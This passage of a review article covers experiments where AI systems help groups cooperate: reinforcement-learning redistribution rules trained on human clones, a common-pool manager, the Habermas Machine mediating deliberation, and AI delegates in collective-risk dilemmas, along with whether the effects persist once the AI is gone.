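3. They added a model of how people vote. If a player's total payout under rule A exceeds their payout under rule B by d times what they receive in a round, they vote for A with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1.4d)). A difference of one round's coins gives a probability of about 80%.
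4. They used reinforcement learning to find a redistribution rule that won as many of the clones' votes as possible against a rival rule.
5. New groups of four people played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival, then voted on which to use in a paid bonus game.
6. The data from these games improved the clones, and the researchers repeated the process.

The rule that emerged pays people mainly according to the fraction of their coins they contribute, like the liberal egalitarian rule, but it returns almost nothing to anyone who contributes less than about half of their coins. It won a majority of the votes against every rival.

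| Rival | Share of votes for the AI's rule | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 66.2% | 776 |
| Libertarian | 60.8% | 740 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 54.5% | 1,744 |
| Rule trained without human data | 57.2% | 736 |
| People trained to redistribute the coins | 62.4% | 244 |

The fourth comparison comes closest to a controlled test of human data in this pairing. The rival rule was trained by the same method, but with simulated players that had learned to maximise their own earnings instead of copying people. It paid out mainly to the three poorer players, who had most of the votes. When people played under this rule, the rich player soon stopped contributing, which hurt everyone, and the groups earned less in total than groups under the rule trained on human data. When all four players received 10 coins each, the two rules performed almost identically, and the one trained on human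 data got 71 of 148 votes (48%). In the unequal games, it got about 60% of the votes.

Human data was therefore useful where people behaved differently from the simulated earners. The data affected the AI only through the AI's simulated partners, as in the Overcooked study by Carroll and colleagues. The result does not support starting from human behaviour in the stricter sense, because neither the rule nor the network that found it behaves like a person. It better supports using clones of people to test a rule before imposing it on anyone.

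A popular rule can also be unfair to a minority. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that maximising votes could favour the many at the expense of the few. Their game offers some protection against this, because the poorer players need the rich player's contributions, but a minority with nothing to withdraw would have no such leverage.

### Keeping a common pool alive

In a later study, *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) gave an AI control of a pool of 200 units, which it shared out among four people each round. They could keep their units or return some to the pool, and returned units grew by 40%. If each person received 50 units, they could keep about 14 and return 36, which would grow back to about 50. Someone who kept all 50 gained more in that round but shrank the pool for everyone, and the group could lose it for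 good.

The researchers again used recorded games to build models that imitate people, and trained the AI on these models, this time to maximise the players' earnings. They then compared the AI with three fixed rules in 160 groups, 40 for the AI and 40 for each rule.

Equal shares rewarded free-riding, and only 5% of those games reached round 40 with all four people still receiving units. Sharing in proportion to what people had returned in the previous round kept 60% of games going, but never with all four people, because anyone who returned nothing once received nothing afterwards. Under the AI, 65% of games lasted, more than half of them with everyone still taking part. The players took home about two and a half times as much as under the best fixed rule, and divided it more equally.

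The AI typically cut people off for one to five rounds after they returned nothing, then made them a generous offer. This resembles generous tit-for-tat. The AI was also stricter when the pool was low and shared more equally when it was full. It learned this forgiving policy by trying to raise the clones' total earnings, not by copying forgiving people.

The preprint of the study, *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024), describes a simple substitute. It shares out a fraction w of the pool equally and the rest according to what people returned, with

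w = (pool size / 200)²²

When the pool holds 180 units, w is only about 0.1, so the rule rewards past contributions until the pool is nearly full. In a second experiment, players earned about as much under this rule as under the AI. Players later earned somewhat more under a retrained version of the AI, but their earnings were less equal. People clearly preferred the simple rule, which they found fairer and easier to understand. The researchers had chosen its exponent by testing many values on the clones, so the simple rule also depends partly on human data.

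### Finding words that a group can agree on

An AI can also mediate without deciding who gets what. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler and colleagues, 2024), a system called the Habermas Machine helped groups discuss social and political questions. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), the system combines two language models. One drafts candidate statements for the group from the participants' written opinions, and the other predicts how strongly people will endorse each one. Participants then criticise the chosen statement, and the system revises it.

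The study's 5,734 participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*. That is a modest lead, and the system's speed may matter more in practice, because one human mediator can attend to only a few groups. Groups were also less divided after the AI's mediation, but Tessler and colleagues found no such change when people only shared their opinions with each other. The results were similar in a citizens' assembly whose members reflected the country's demographics.

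*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) reports that an AI mediator's first statements represented majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers. Its revised statements gave minority views extra weight, although a mediator that looks for broad approval might be expected to ignore minorities. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* discusses a deeper objection from Volpe, who argues that an AI that optimises for consensus may undermine people's freedom to reason together. Volpe also argues that the philosopher Jürgen Habermas did not hold that deliberation should aim at consensus.

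This system depends on human data more clearly than the planners do. Its language models need human text to write for people, and predicting endorsement requires some record of what people endorse. But participants give up little by agreeing on a statement. They did not have to pay for a shared project or keep to a deal, so the study shows that an AI can reduce disagreement, which may or may not lead to more cooperation.

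### Acting through a delegate

People may also let an AI make their choices for them. Two studies tested this in a collective-risk dilemma, where people contribute to a public good and keep the rest of their money only if the group reaches a target. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that participants cooperated more, and their groups succeeded more often, when they let an artificial agent play for them. The improvement was smaller in groups that mixed people and agents. In the mixed groups that succeeded, people tended to contribute more at the beginning.

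One possible reason is that choosing a delegate commits a person in advance. Someone who plays for themselves can wait to see whether others will contribute, and if everyone waits, the group may run out of time. A delegate that contributes from the first round removes the temptation to wait, whether or not it has learned anything from people.

In *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos et al., 2025), people programmed their own delegates. As the title indicates, the programs solved the dilemma accurately but without precision. Precision matters when a group must reach a fixed target. If six people need 120 units between them and the totals vary evenly around 120, about half the groups will fall short and lose their money. The delegates followed participants' instructions, so the result concerns how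 well people can express a cooperative strategy, not how well an AI can learn one from data.

Delegation works less well if people can benefit from an agent's generosity without giving anything up themselves. Hintze and Adami simulated this case by letting each player set how often the agents around them contributed, with the contributions coming from the agents rather than the player. Players evolved to make the agents contribute but became no more willing to contribute themselves. Hintze and Adami give the example of a driver who programs other cars to let the driver in from a slip road. The other cars wait, so the driver loses nothing. In the collective-risk games, by contrast, the agent plays with its owner's stake.

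### When the AI is gone

If people cooperate only while an AI manages the incentives, the AI has not taught them to treat each other better. Mutzner and colleagues tested for a lasting effect by following their group game with a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, which each person believed they were playing with another member of their group. People who had contributed more in the group game were more likely to cooperate, but whether they had thought an AI was in the group made no significant difference. The bots had barely changed contributions during the group game, so there was little effect to carry over.

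Koster and colleagues had 80 groups play three games in a row, some groups under the retrained AI and some under the proportional rule. From the first game to the third, players' earnings rose under the AI and fell under the proportional rule. So people kept responding to the AI after the novelty had worn off, and seemed to learn how to do well under it. Since the AI ran all three games for these groups, they may have learned only how to deal with the AI, not with each other.

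A fourth game without the AI would help separate these possibilities. Some groups would stay together and others would mix with strangers, all under equal shares. If people had come to trust particular partners, only the groups that stayed together should keep cooperating. If they had learned a more general habit of cooperating, the mixed groups should keep cooperating too. To test whether human data contributes to such a habit, the researchers would also need groups that had first played under a rule trained without human data.

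How long an effect lasts probably also depends on what the AI changed. Once a group has found a valid colouring, nobody gains by changing colour, so the solution should last after the bots are removed. A planner that recommends links leaves a network behind, and cooperators may stay connected to each other for some time. But in the model with copying agents, people gain by contributing only because the agents match each contribution. If the agents leave a five-player game in which the pool doubles, each contributed unit again returns only 0.4 to the contributor, and people have the same reason to free-ride as before.
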